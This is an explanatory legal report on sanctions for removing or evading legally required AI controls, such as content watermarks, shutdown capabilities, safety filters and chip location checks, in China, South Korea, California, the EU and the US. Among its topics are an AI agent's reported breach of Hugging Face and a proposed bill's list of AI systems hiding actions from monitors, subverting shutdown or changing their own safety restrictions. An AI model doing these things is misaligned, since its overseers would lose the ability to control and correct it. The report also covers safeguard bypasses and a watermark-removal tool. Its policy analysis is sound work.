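# Penalties for Disabling or Evading Legally Required AI Controls

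## What is a mandatory AI governance layer, and what counts as evading or modifying it?

A mandatory AI governance layer is the set of controls that the law requires someone to keep in or around an AI system. A required control can be software, such as a hidden watermark in a generated image, or a routine that people follow, such as a regular audit of where a company keeps its chips. Someone who removes or gets around a required control may face a penalty, and the penalty depends on the country, the control and the person.

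Lawmakers usually place the duty on the company that builds or runs the system, but the person who defeats the control may be a customer, a reseller or a stranger who never signed an agreement. A law can therefore require a control in detail and still leave nobody to punish for removing it.

AI companies also install many safeguards that no law requires. Disabling or evading one may breach a contract or violate a computer crime statute, but it doesn't violate rules about required controls.

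### Four kinds of control

A content mark shows that AI made or altered a piece of content. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, require both labels that users can see or hear and hidden labels in the file's metadata that record the service provider and a reference number for the content.

A shutdown capability lets an operator stop, suspend or throttle a system on demand. The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large operators to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

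European law indirectly requires some of the safeguards that keep a model from producing forbidden output. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the sale of certain AI systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. As the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An ordinary image generator therefore needs safeguards to stay on the market. The recitals, or explanatory preamble, of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give examples: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and detecting abusive users. Some of these safeguards are inside the model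 and others run on the provider's servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the server-side safeguards don't come with it.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips to help reveal whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill, defines "chip security mechanism" broadly to include remote location pings, on-site audits and attestations. Attestations are signed statements that a control is present or that every chip is accounted for. The Act is close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Eastland (2026), in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the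 final defence package.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware controls by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and the same distinction can be applied to controls outside hardware. Someone who disables a shutdown capability, which is an enforcement control, takes away a power that the operator or the state had, and the loss becomes clear when anyone tries to use it. Content marks and location checks only provide information, so defeating one leaves the authorities with missing or false information, and they may never find out.

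### Six things a person, or a machine, can do to a control

The simplest breach is never installing the control, but this is a breach only for those required to install it. The Kill Switch Act, for instance, would cover only operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology, so a smaller company with no shutdown capability would not violate it.

Tampering means removing, disabling or altering a control that is already in place. The control can be the generator's ability to label its output or the labels themselves. California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) deals with a licensee who modifies a generator so that it can no longer embed hidden marks, which affects everything the generator makes from then on. The Chinese Measures forbid "any organization or individual" from deleting or altering the labels. People describe both as "removing the watermark", but a violation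 of the Chinese rule may involve only a teenager editing a single picture.

Evading a control means getting around it without removing or changing it. A person who gets a forbidden answer out of an unmodified model has evaded a safeguard, while a person who retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing has tampered with one. If a safeguard is easy to bypass, it may have been inadequate to begin with. Under the European recitals, a provider judging whether its safeguards are adequate must allow for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, so the same bypass can count against both the user and the provider.

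Another category is supplying tools for evasion, which US copyright law calls trafficking. The supplier may never touch a mark or model. The Chinese Measures expressly ban supplying both tools and services. This conduct is hard to define well, because researchers may use the same label-stripping software to test how durable the labels are.

A person can also leave the control alone, or leave it broken, and falsify the evidence that it works. Examples would be a false attestation about the location of chips or a false report to the government that a shutdown had taken place. The Kill Switch Act seems designed to address this, because an operator that receives an emergency order would have to confirm that it had complied, and the Department of Homeland Security would then have to check by audit, inspection or similar means. The reverse problem arises with content marks when someone puts an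 AI label on a genuine photograph to discredit it. China's ban on "fabricated" labels seems broad enough to cover that.

Statutes often group tampering, evasion and falsified evidence under one word. The House text of the Chip Security Act describes tampering as including efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. The previous year's version, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had almost the same list without "falsify". A broad word is convenient for a regulator who wants to hear about anything suspicious, but it is less safe as the basis for a prosecution. Courts in many countries read criminal statutes narrowly, and a ban on "removing" a control may not cover someone who left it in place and bypassed it.

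The last kind of conduct is an AI system's interference with its own controls, which the Kill Switch Act is unusual in covering. Its list of "covered incidents" includes a system hiding an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, subverting such a mechanism, and changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation. Structured testing does not count. Software cannot be fined, so the consequences fall on the operator, who would have to report the incident within 15 days and might be ordered to shut the system down. Under the bill, failing to report the incident or ignoring the order would be a violation, but the incident itself would not. One item on the list, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, does not specify who or what commits it, so it appears to cover sabotage by an employee as well as by a model.

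### The families of sanction

A civil penalty is money owed to the state without a criminal conviction, and it is called an administrative fine when a regulator sets it. In the EU, the maximum fine for breaching the new ban on sexual deepfake systems is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failing to put machine-readable marks on AI output, the maximum is €15 million or 3% (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under California's Act, a public lawyer sues in court for $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider in breach for 30 days owes $150,000, a modest sum for a company with a million users.

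Damages go to the injured party, who generally has to show a loss and that the defendant caused it. This can work in AI cases. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a privacy suit against the facial recognition company Clearview AI that ended in a $50 million settlement. Damages work less well for tampering, because it is often unclear who has lost what when someone removes a mark from a file.

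An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It carries no fine itself, but disobeying it is contempt of court, which can lead to fines or jail. California's Act relies on injunctions against a licensee who keeps using a generator after losing the licence to it.

Private companies can also impose a sanction by revoking a licence. Under the same Act, a provider that discovers a licensee has disabled the marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Public authorities can similarly cut off access to a market, as when a regulator orders a product off sale or a government refuses an export licence. For a firm that depends on sales in one large market, this can hurt more than a fine.

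Criminal punishment means a fine or prison after a conviction, usually in a case the state brings. Neither the California Act nor the Kill Switch Act contains a criminal offence. The Chinese Measures leave punishment to other laws. The Chip Security Act comes closest to imposing criminal punishment, because it would treat a breach as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, a 2018 statute with criminal and civil penalties.

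### What the person knew, and how sure a court must be

Most sanctions depend on what the person knew or intended, which lawyers call the mental state. The lowest standard is strict liability, under which the breach is enough, whatever the reason for it. The next is negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. Many criminal codes then have recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. Knowledge is a higher standard, and the highest is purpose, which means acting in order to bring about the forbidden result.

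AI control laws and bills already span most levels of fault. Under the Kill Switch Act, an operator could owe a penalty whatever its state of mind, and its "degree of culpability" would affect only the amount. A technical defect that the operator fixes within 30 days of discovering it would not be a violation. The European ban holds providers to what was reasonably foreseeable, a standard close to negligence, but covers users only if they act with the prohibited purpose. It applies to a user who bypasses a safeguard to make non-consensual sexual images, but not to one who produces such an image by accident or bypasses the safeguard to make something lawful. Bypassing the control is therefore not an offence in itself under this provision.

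In California, a provider must revoke the licence only if it knows what the licensee did, so a provider that never looks may never have to act. SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act, would make explicit that providers have no duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1000* (2026). The bill was still pending when Morgan Lewis published *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) in August. China's Measures use the word "maliciously" without defining it. The word presumably excludes accidental loss of a label, but it is unclear whether it excludes cropping out a label because it spoils the picture.

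A criminal case also requires stronger proof. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the party bringing a civil case usually has to show that its account is more likely than not. A prosecutor has to prove every element of the crime, normally including the mental state, beyond reasonable doubt. The reason is the harm a wrong verdict does. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant did it, *W* the harm of punishing an innocent person and *F* the harm of letting a guilty one go. Punishment does less expected harm than release when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pF*, which rearranges to *p* > *W*/(*W* + *F*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *W* is ten times *F*, the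 threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts generally refuse to attach a number to reasonable doubt, and many continental European judges must reach a firm conviction in civil cases as well, so the formula explains the direction of the gap better than its size.

This gap is an obstacle for required controls. SB 1000's author concedes, in the committee's analysis, that some marking methods cannot yet survive file compression or conversion to another format. An image without a mark may have lost it through ordinary handling, come from a generator that never added one, or had it removed on purpose. The file alone is rarely enough to determine which happened, and it provides almost no evidence of intent.

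### Four people in three countries

In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A ships a model with a shutdown capability and content marks, both of which A's law requires. A reseller in country B removes both, using a tool that a programmer in country C wrote, and sells the modified model to a customer in country A. The laws of B and C may or may not require either control.

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven kinds of actor, from chip makers to end users. The developer and the customer fit easily into that scheme, and the reseller is roughly what they call an application deployer. The programmer is harder to place, though the reseller might have failed without the programmer's tool.

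The developer complied with the law. It is unclear whether it owes anything more once it learns what happened, or whether it could do anything if the model is open-weight and the reseller already has a copy. The reseller might be a tamperer or the seller of a new product that never had the controls, which are different breaches with different penalties. If A were an EU member state, the reseller's location might not matter, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) applies to providers who sell into the Union wherever they are based, but it is unclear whether a reseller counts as a provider.

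The programmer may have broken no law in C. Should it matter whether the programmer knew what the tool was for, only suspected it, or published it for free and never heard of the reseller? The customer may have bought the model because the controls were missing, or may not have known they existed. And if a court in A decides that the reseller owes a large penalty or belongs in prison, who in B has any reason to help enforce the decision?

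## What happens to someone who removes an AI content mark?

Someone who removes an AI content mark usually faces no penalty under the law that required the mark. California, the European Union and South Korea require AI companies to mark what their generators produce, but none of them punishes a member of the public who later removes the mark. China forbids removal, though the cases its regulators have publicised mostly involve content that nobody labelled.

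### China

China's central government bans maliciously removing AI labels. The same article of its labelling Measures also requires anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function, whether or not they act maliciously. A person who strips the label from an AI-generated video and posts it as real footage therefore breaks both rules. The failure to declare is much easier to prove, because the regulator only has to show that AI made the video and that the poster didn't disclose this. It doesn't have to find out who removed the label or why.

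Malice matters more for people who never post anything, such as a freelancer who cleans up files for clients.

A missing label can also be lawful. A provider may give a user a file without a visible label on request, as long as the service agreement states the user's duty to label it. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months. A regulator could use those logs to tell whether a user asked for a file without a visible label or erased the label. But the regulator would need to know which provider to ask, and the provider's name is in the hidden label, which the user may also have erased.

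The regulator accepted some of this weakness to keep costs down. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article by Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Yu explains that digital watermarks are more robust than metadata but would have been too burdensome for small websites. The hidden label keeps information only about the last platform that distributed the file, and platforms have no general duty to detect unlabelled AI content, so there is little evidence of where a label disappeared.

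The internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities have to punish violations of the Measures under other laws. The best indication of which laws apply is an April 2026 case against the Jianying and Maoxiang apps and the Jimeng AI website for poor labelling. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the interim rules on generative AI and the labelling Measures. Only the Cybersecurity Law was passed by the national legislature, so the heavier penalties presumably come from it.

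The sanctions regulators announced in that case were fairly mild. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries, orders to fix the problem and warnings, and says regulators also penalised the individuals responsible. EFE's *China sanciona a plataformas digitales por no etiquetar contenido generado con IA* (2026) reports that the CAC called for "severe" sanctions against those people, but gives no amount.

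Ordinary users mostly lose their posts or their accounts. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that the first big action came in February 2026, when the CAC ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content for missing AI labels. According to Yu's article, platforms had by then added prominent notices to more than 220 million pieces of AI content. Regulators therefore had about one item removed for every 400 that platforms flagged, though nobody knows how many unlabelled items went unnoticed.

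Later totals are larger but less specific to labelling. In May the CAC announced penalties for more than 98,000 accounts, and ECNS's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) lists missing AI labels among the violations, alongside unsourced news and staged drama. Its examples of unlabelled AI content include videos of dogs cooking. By September a separate campaign had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, but Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes the campaign's targets as false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors.

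None of these figures covers only people who removed a label. According to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026), Yu promised "firm action" against those who provide tools that undermine labelling, and the first phase of the campaign took down more than 1,300 AI-related product listings. Some of those listings may have offered label removal, but the report doesn't describe the products.

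Losing an account can be a serious penalty for someone who earns a living from it. It also requires no trial, which probably makes it more useful to the regulator than a ban that applies only to malicious removal.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires AI businesses to mark their output, and those that don't can receive an administrative fine. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported in May that there was no basis for punishing anyone who damaged, forged or altered a mark once the content was in circulation. The science ministry has issued labelling guidelines, but they aren't binding. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, pointed out that the Act also leaves out platforms such as YouTube, and suggested adding a "distributor" category to the law.

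Two bills would fill the gap. Kim Dae-sik of the People Power Party proposed amending the Basic Act to add criminal penalties for damaging, forging or altering a mark, including a fine of up to 20 million won. Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party proposed amending the country's main internet statute to ban the same conduct when people distribute AI content, with administrative fines of up to 10 million won. Cho's bill would also require larger platforms to support marks and take technical steps to protect them. Both bills were still proposals in May 2026.

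Cho's ban applies to distribution, so it probably wouldn't cover someone who removes a mark and keeps the file, while Kim's might. Kim's version would also require a criminal case, with the higher standard of proof that involves.

Korean police already pursue the worst uses of unmarked content. They recorded 1,827 deepfake sex crimes in the year to October 2025 and arrested 1,438 people. Making those images is a crime whether or not they carry a mark. The removal offence in either bill would therefore matter mainly where the content is legal and deception is the only harm, or where police can prove only the removal.

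### California

California's AI Transparency Act was amended only weeks after it took effect. The governor signed the amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, and it came into force the same day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The Act used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers anyone who produces a generator publicly accessible in California, whatever its size. The penalty is still $5,000 a day.

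SB 1000 also abolished the 96-hour deadline for revoking a tampering licensee's licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that learns a licensee has modified its system to stop adding marks now has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using and offering the system, including any copies, so up to a week can pass between the provider's discovery and the licensee's deadline. The licensee must also report to the provider on what it did. If it doesn't report, or if it admits that it took neither step, the provider must notify the state Attorney General.

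A licensee who removes the marks therefore seems to get several days' grace after being caught, however many unmarked images the system produced beforehand. If the licensee still refuses to comply, public lawyers can sue for an injunction and legal fees under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which amended the Act. The $5,000 penalty applies to any "violator", which might seem to include licensees, but a court would probably limit the remedies against them to those in the clause that specifically covers licensees.

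Even the injunction might be in doubt. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary on the August draft, points out that the licensee rules had moved to a different subdivision while the injunction clause still cited the old one. The legislature may have fixed this before the final vote. If it didn't, any licensee's lawyer would raise the error, though a court could still read the clause as lawmakers obviously meant it.

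The softer procedure seems to respond to an objection from open-source companies. In June, GitHub, the software maker Mozilla, and the AI companies Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs jointly argued that mandatory revocation conflicts with open-source licences, which are perpetual and irrevocable. A provider can now send a notice instead of revoking the licence. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill left model developers to police their customers and asked for duties that would bind licensees directly, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law only partly meets that request, because the licensee's 96 hours start when the provider sends a notice.

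The procedure may do very little for open-weight models, because it applies only when the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has made the change, and the provider has no duty to look. A developer who posts a model for anyone to download rarely knows who has it. The Build also points out that the law requires hidden marks to be extraordinarily difficult to remove, but whoever downloads a model controls all of it. The draft didn't settle whether the exception for what is "technically feasible" excuses open-weight developers from most of the duty or whether publishing such models in California is close to illegal.

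Users in California have no duty to preserve a mark. Someone who downloads a marked picture, removes the mark and posts the picture has not violated the Act.

From 1 January 2027 the Act will also bind two kinds of intermediary. Social media, file-sharing, messaging and search services with more than 2 million monthly users must not knowingly strip provenance data from content that people upload or share. Provenance data records where a file came from and how it changed. The ban covers only data in a widely adopted standard format, and only as far as preserving it is technically feasible. A platform whose ordinary compression destroys marks might rely on the feasibility exception, at least until someone shows that a better method was available.

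Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required marks. Of all California's rules, this one comes closest to dealing with a reseller who removes a model's marking function and puts the result online, because it cuts off the reseller's distribution. The end of the million-user threshold greatly widens the rule. The Build estimates that the old threshold covered perhaps a dozen companies, whereas a host must now consider every generator on its site. The Build also predicts that hosts will respond with crude filters or by blocking Californians. The provision that counts each day as a separate violation doesn't mention hosting sites, though, so a host that leaves one noncompliant model up for a month may owe $5,000 where a social media platform would owe $150,000.

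California also came close to banning the distribution of removal tools through AB 3211, a broader provenance bill that failed in the legislature in August 2024. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026) found that the ban did not return in later amendments. SB 1000 doesn't seem to have revived it, since Morrison Foerster's account of the changes includes nothing about tools. SB 1000 did add a $50,000 penalty, ten times that for an ordinary violation, for providers who avoid marking altogether by falsely claiming the temporary exemption for assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak.

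Other American proposals were pending in May 2026, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). New York's Stop Deepfakes Act would require generators to attach provenance data and social platforms to preserve it. In Congress, the COPIED Act would direct the federal standards agency to write standards for provenance and watermarking.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized companies.

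The marking duty doesn't apply to a user who removes a mark. Edwards (2026) concludes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that the duty falls on providers, not on third parties who don't make AI systems. This is an internet law scholar's blog post, not a court ruling, but the wording of the article that imposes the duty supports the reading.

The Act separately obliges deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in the course of their work, to disclose when content is a deepfake. An advertising agency that strips the mark from a fake video of a politician and publishes it as real would breach that duty and face the same maximum fine. The breach would be the failure to disclose, so it would make no difference if the mark had come off by accident. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, and it doesn't apply to someone who strips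 the mark and publishes the video at home for fun, because that person isn't a deployer.

Removal can also cause trouble for the provider. Article 50 requires marks to be as effective and robust as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which would carry weight in an enforcement case, calls on signatories to consider plausible attacks on their marks and encourages them to update that assessment often. If a simple, well-known method defeats a provider's marks, a regulator could ask why the provider didn't plan for it. Article 50 does not penalize the person who removes the marks.

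Neither California nor the EU had brought an enforcement action when the duties began in August, though the image generator Midjourney was already an obvious candidate for one. ComplexDiscovery cites a Tech Times report that could find no content credentials or pixel watermark in Midjourney's output, but cautions that failing to find a mark doesn't establish a violation. If regulators have trouble proving that a well-known company never added marks, they would have far more trouble proving that an unknown person removed one.

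### A removal tool for Claude's text

A test of these laws came within weeks, in August 2026, when a developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool that he says can remove watermarks from text generated by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic had announced that it would embed the watermarks to comply with Article 50.

Meyer says he objects to how Anthropic marks text and doesn't want to help anyone commit fraud. Other people had complained too. The mark appears on text that Claude merely helped with, and some fiction writers feared readers would think a machine wrote the whole book. Anthropic says a detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Edwards has little sympathy and suggests that writers with this worry avoid Claude.

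Meyer doesn't appear to have broken any of the content-mark laws. The EU duty applies to Anthropic. Edwards thinks Anthropic isn't in trouble either, as long as its precautions are in line with the state of the art, because the law doesn't require a mark that nobody can remove.

California's Act does not ban tools for removing marks. Edwards suggests that the Act may be another reason for Anthropic's watermark, but this seems wrong, because the Act's marking duty covers images, video and audio, not text. California law therefore does not require the mark that Meyer's tool removes.

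As of May, South Korea had no penalty for removing an AI content mark. As Digital Today describes them, the two bills on the subject deal with damaging marks and don't mention supplying tools to do so.

China bans supplying such tools, and the ban appears to cover Meyer's, but two details make that doubtful. The ban protects labels "provided for in these Measures", which probably don't include a watermark that an American company adds to satisfy European law. The supplier must also be helping others to act maliciously. Meyer could argue that his users are honest writers correcting a misleading signal, and a Chinese regulator could reply that a tool open to everyone will certainly reach dishonest ones. The Measures don't specify whether a toolmaker has to know what particular users intend.

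That leaves contract law and criminal law. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid bypassing its protective measures, so the company could suspend Meyer's account or sue for breach of contract, though Edwards doubts that it wants the bad publicity. Edwards also mentions a British offence of supplying hacking tools, but thinks it would be hard to prove.

The more likely consequences are indirect. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of a removal tool as strong evidence against someone they already suspect. A seller who passes off machine-written reviews as customers' own is liable for the deception, and would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake after running the reviews through such a tool. The tools also help defendants, because once they are common, a lawyer can argue that a missing mark proves nothing. A judge without training in digital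 forensics will then have to decide who is right.

### Who is bound, and what they risk

| Jurisdiction | Person bound | Conduct | Maximum sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Anyone | Maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or hiding a label, or supplying tools or services for it | Left to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 September 2025 |
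| China | Users who post AI content | Not declaring it | Left to other laws; in practice, loss of posts or account | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI businesses | Not marking output | Administrative fine | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| South Korea, Kim bill | People who tamper with marks | Damaging, forging or altering a mark | Criminal penalties, including a fine of 20 million won | Proposed as of May 2026 |
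| South Korea, Cho bill | Distributors and larger platforms | Damaging, forging or altering a mark in distribution; not protecting marks | Administrative fine of 10 million won | Proposed as of May 2026 |
| California | Providers | Not marking output, or not acting on a licensee's known tampering | $5,000 per violation per day | In force; amended 30 September 2026 |
| California | Licensees | Continuing to use or offer a system without marks after notice | Injunction and legal fees | In force, with a possible drafting error |
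| California | Large platforms | Knowingly stripping provenance data | $5,000 per violation per day | From 1 January 2027 |
| California | Model-hosting sites | Knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add marks | $5,000 per violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| California, AB 3211 | Toolmakers | Distributing removal tools | None | Failed in August 2024 |
| EU | Providers | Not marking output | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force since 2 August 2026; for older systems, since 2 December |
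| EU | Deployers | Not disclosing a deepfake | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU | Other users | Removing a mark | None under the AI Act | No rule |

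## What sanctions back shutdown and safety requirements for powerful models?

None of the main American or European AI laws makes it a crime to disable a powerful model's safeguards. The laws in force mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report accidents, and developers that don't may owe a civil penalty. One bill proposed in the US Congress would require an off switch and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, and a few others would impose prison sentences.

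### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The U.S. House bill text sets two conditions for coverage. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year while offering it to others through an interface or hosted service. A rich company whose frontier model earns little would therefore not be covered, and a developer that only publishes open weights and hosts nothing might not be either. A company that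 sells a product built on someone else's model could be covered, even if it cannot stop the underlying model.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year and would have to consider how developers release their weights, so the definitions might later cover open-weight developers. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

The bill would impose the shutdown duty through a rule, which the department would have 90 days to write. The rule would require companies to maintain the four shutdown abilities described earlier, including the power to suspend both particular accounts and risky patterns of use. The department would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the model, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability or moving a dependent service to an earlier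 version.

The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, as well as the sabotage, concealment and loss of control described earlier. A credible warning that a model was about to cause serious harm would not be enough unless the warning sign was itself a covered incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate.

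A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what it did), warn users, and confirm its compliance for the department to audit. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the department didn't answer within five days. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, and the bill provides for no automatic pause during the court case, so even a company sure of winning would probably comply in the meantime.

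The maximum civil penalty would be $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day a company violates the emergency provisions. Before imposing a penalty, the department would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. It would set the amount based on the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and record, its good-faith efforts, and whether it came forward voluntarily. The Attorney General could also sue, even before a violation happened.

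Under the 30-day cure clause, a minor violation, or one that results from a technical defect, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Because the period starts at discovery, an off switch that had been broken for a year would bring no penalty if the company repaired it promptly once it noticed. The clause has no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose switch failed during a real emergency could argue that it had a month to fix it, which the sponsors almost certainly didn't intend. Someone who deliberately disables the switch shouldn't be able to use the clause, because a deliberate act is not a technical defect, though the company might try to describe it as one if an outsider was responsible.

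The outsider would commit no offence under the bill, which imposes duties and penalties only on covered companies and doesn't provide for prison sentences. If an engineer sabotages the shutdown mechanism, the company may owe $2 million a day for failing to maintain the capability. The engineer would owe nothing, though the department could subpoena them to testify against the company. It is unclear whether the company would have to report the engineer's act, because the bill lists sabotage of a shutdown *instruction* as an incident, and the engineer may act before anyone gives one.

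The bill also mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the exclusion for structured testing would seem to cover the breach that prompted the legislation.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, another Republican besides Moran, also favours a kill-switch requirement. In January Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, so the bill will have a well-placed sponsor if he has to reintroduce it.

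### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the oldest state law on powerful models, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but they choose the safeguards themselves.

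Under SB 53, a developer that disables a safeguard breaches its duty to follow its own safety framework only if it committed to that safeguard in the framework. Suppose a company's framework commits it to filtering requests about biological weapons, and an executive turns the filter off. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company could avoid this breach by amending the framework before removing the filter, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it instead removes the filter without amending the framework and keeps telling the public that it is following the framework, it commits a separate violation, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about compliance.

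SB 53 requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. An intruder's unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 does not penalise the intruder, or an employee who turns off a filter, but it protects employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress this November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations, among his federal proposals.

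New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version borrows heavily from California's law, so the main question is again whether a developer follows its published framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which were reduced in negotiations with the governor.

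Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026), and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July as a first for any state. The audits should make hidden breaches easier to find, though they probably won't change what counts as a breach. Under the other two laws, the state may learn only from a whistleblower or an accident that a developer has quietly dropped a safeguard.

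### The European Union's duties and fines

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models.

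The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding documents, refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model, or ignoring a Commission request to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Under these rules, disabling a safeguard matters if it leaves the risks inadequately mitigated. This standard is broader than California's because a provider can't escape it by rewriting a document. It is also vaguer, because a provider with five overlapping safeguards could argue that it doesn't need one of them. If an outsider alters the model, the Commission might ask whether the provider's cybersecurity was adequate, but it can't use this power to fine the outsider.

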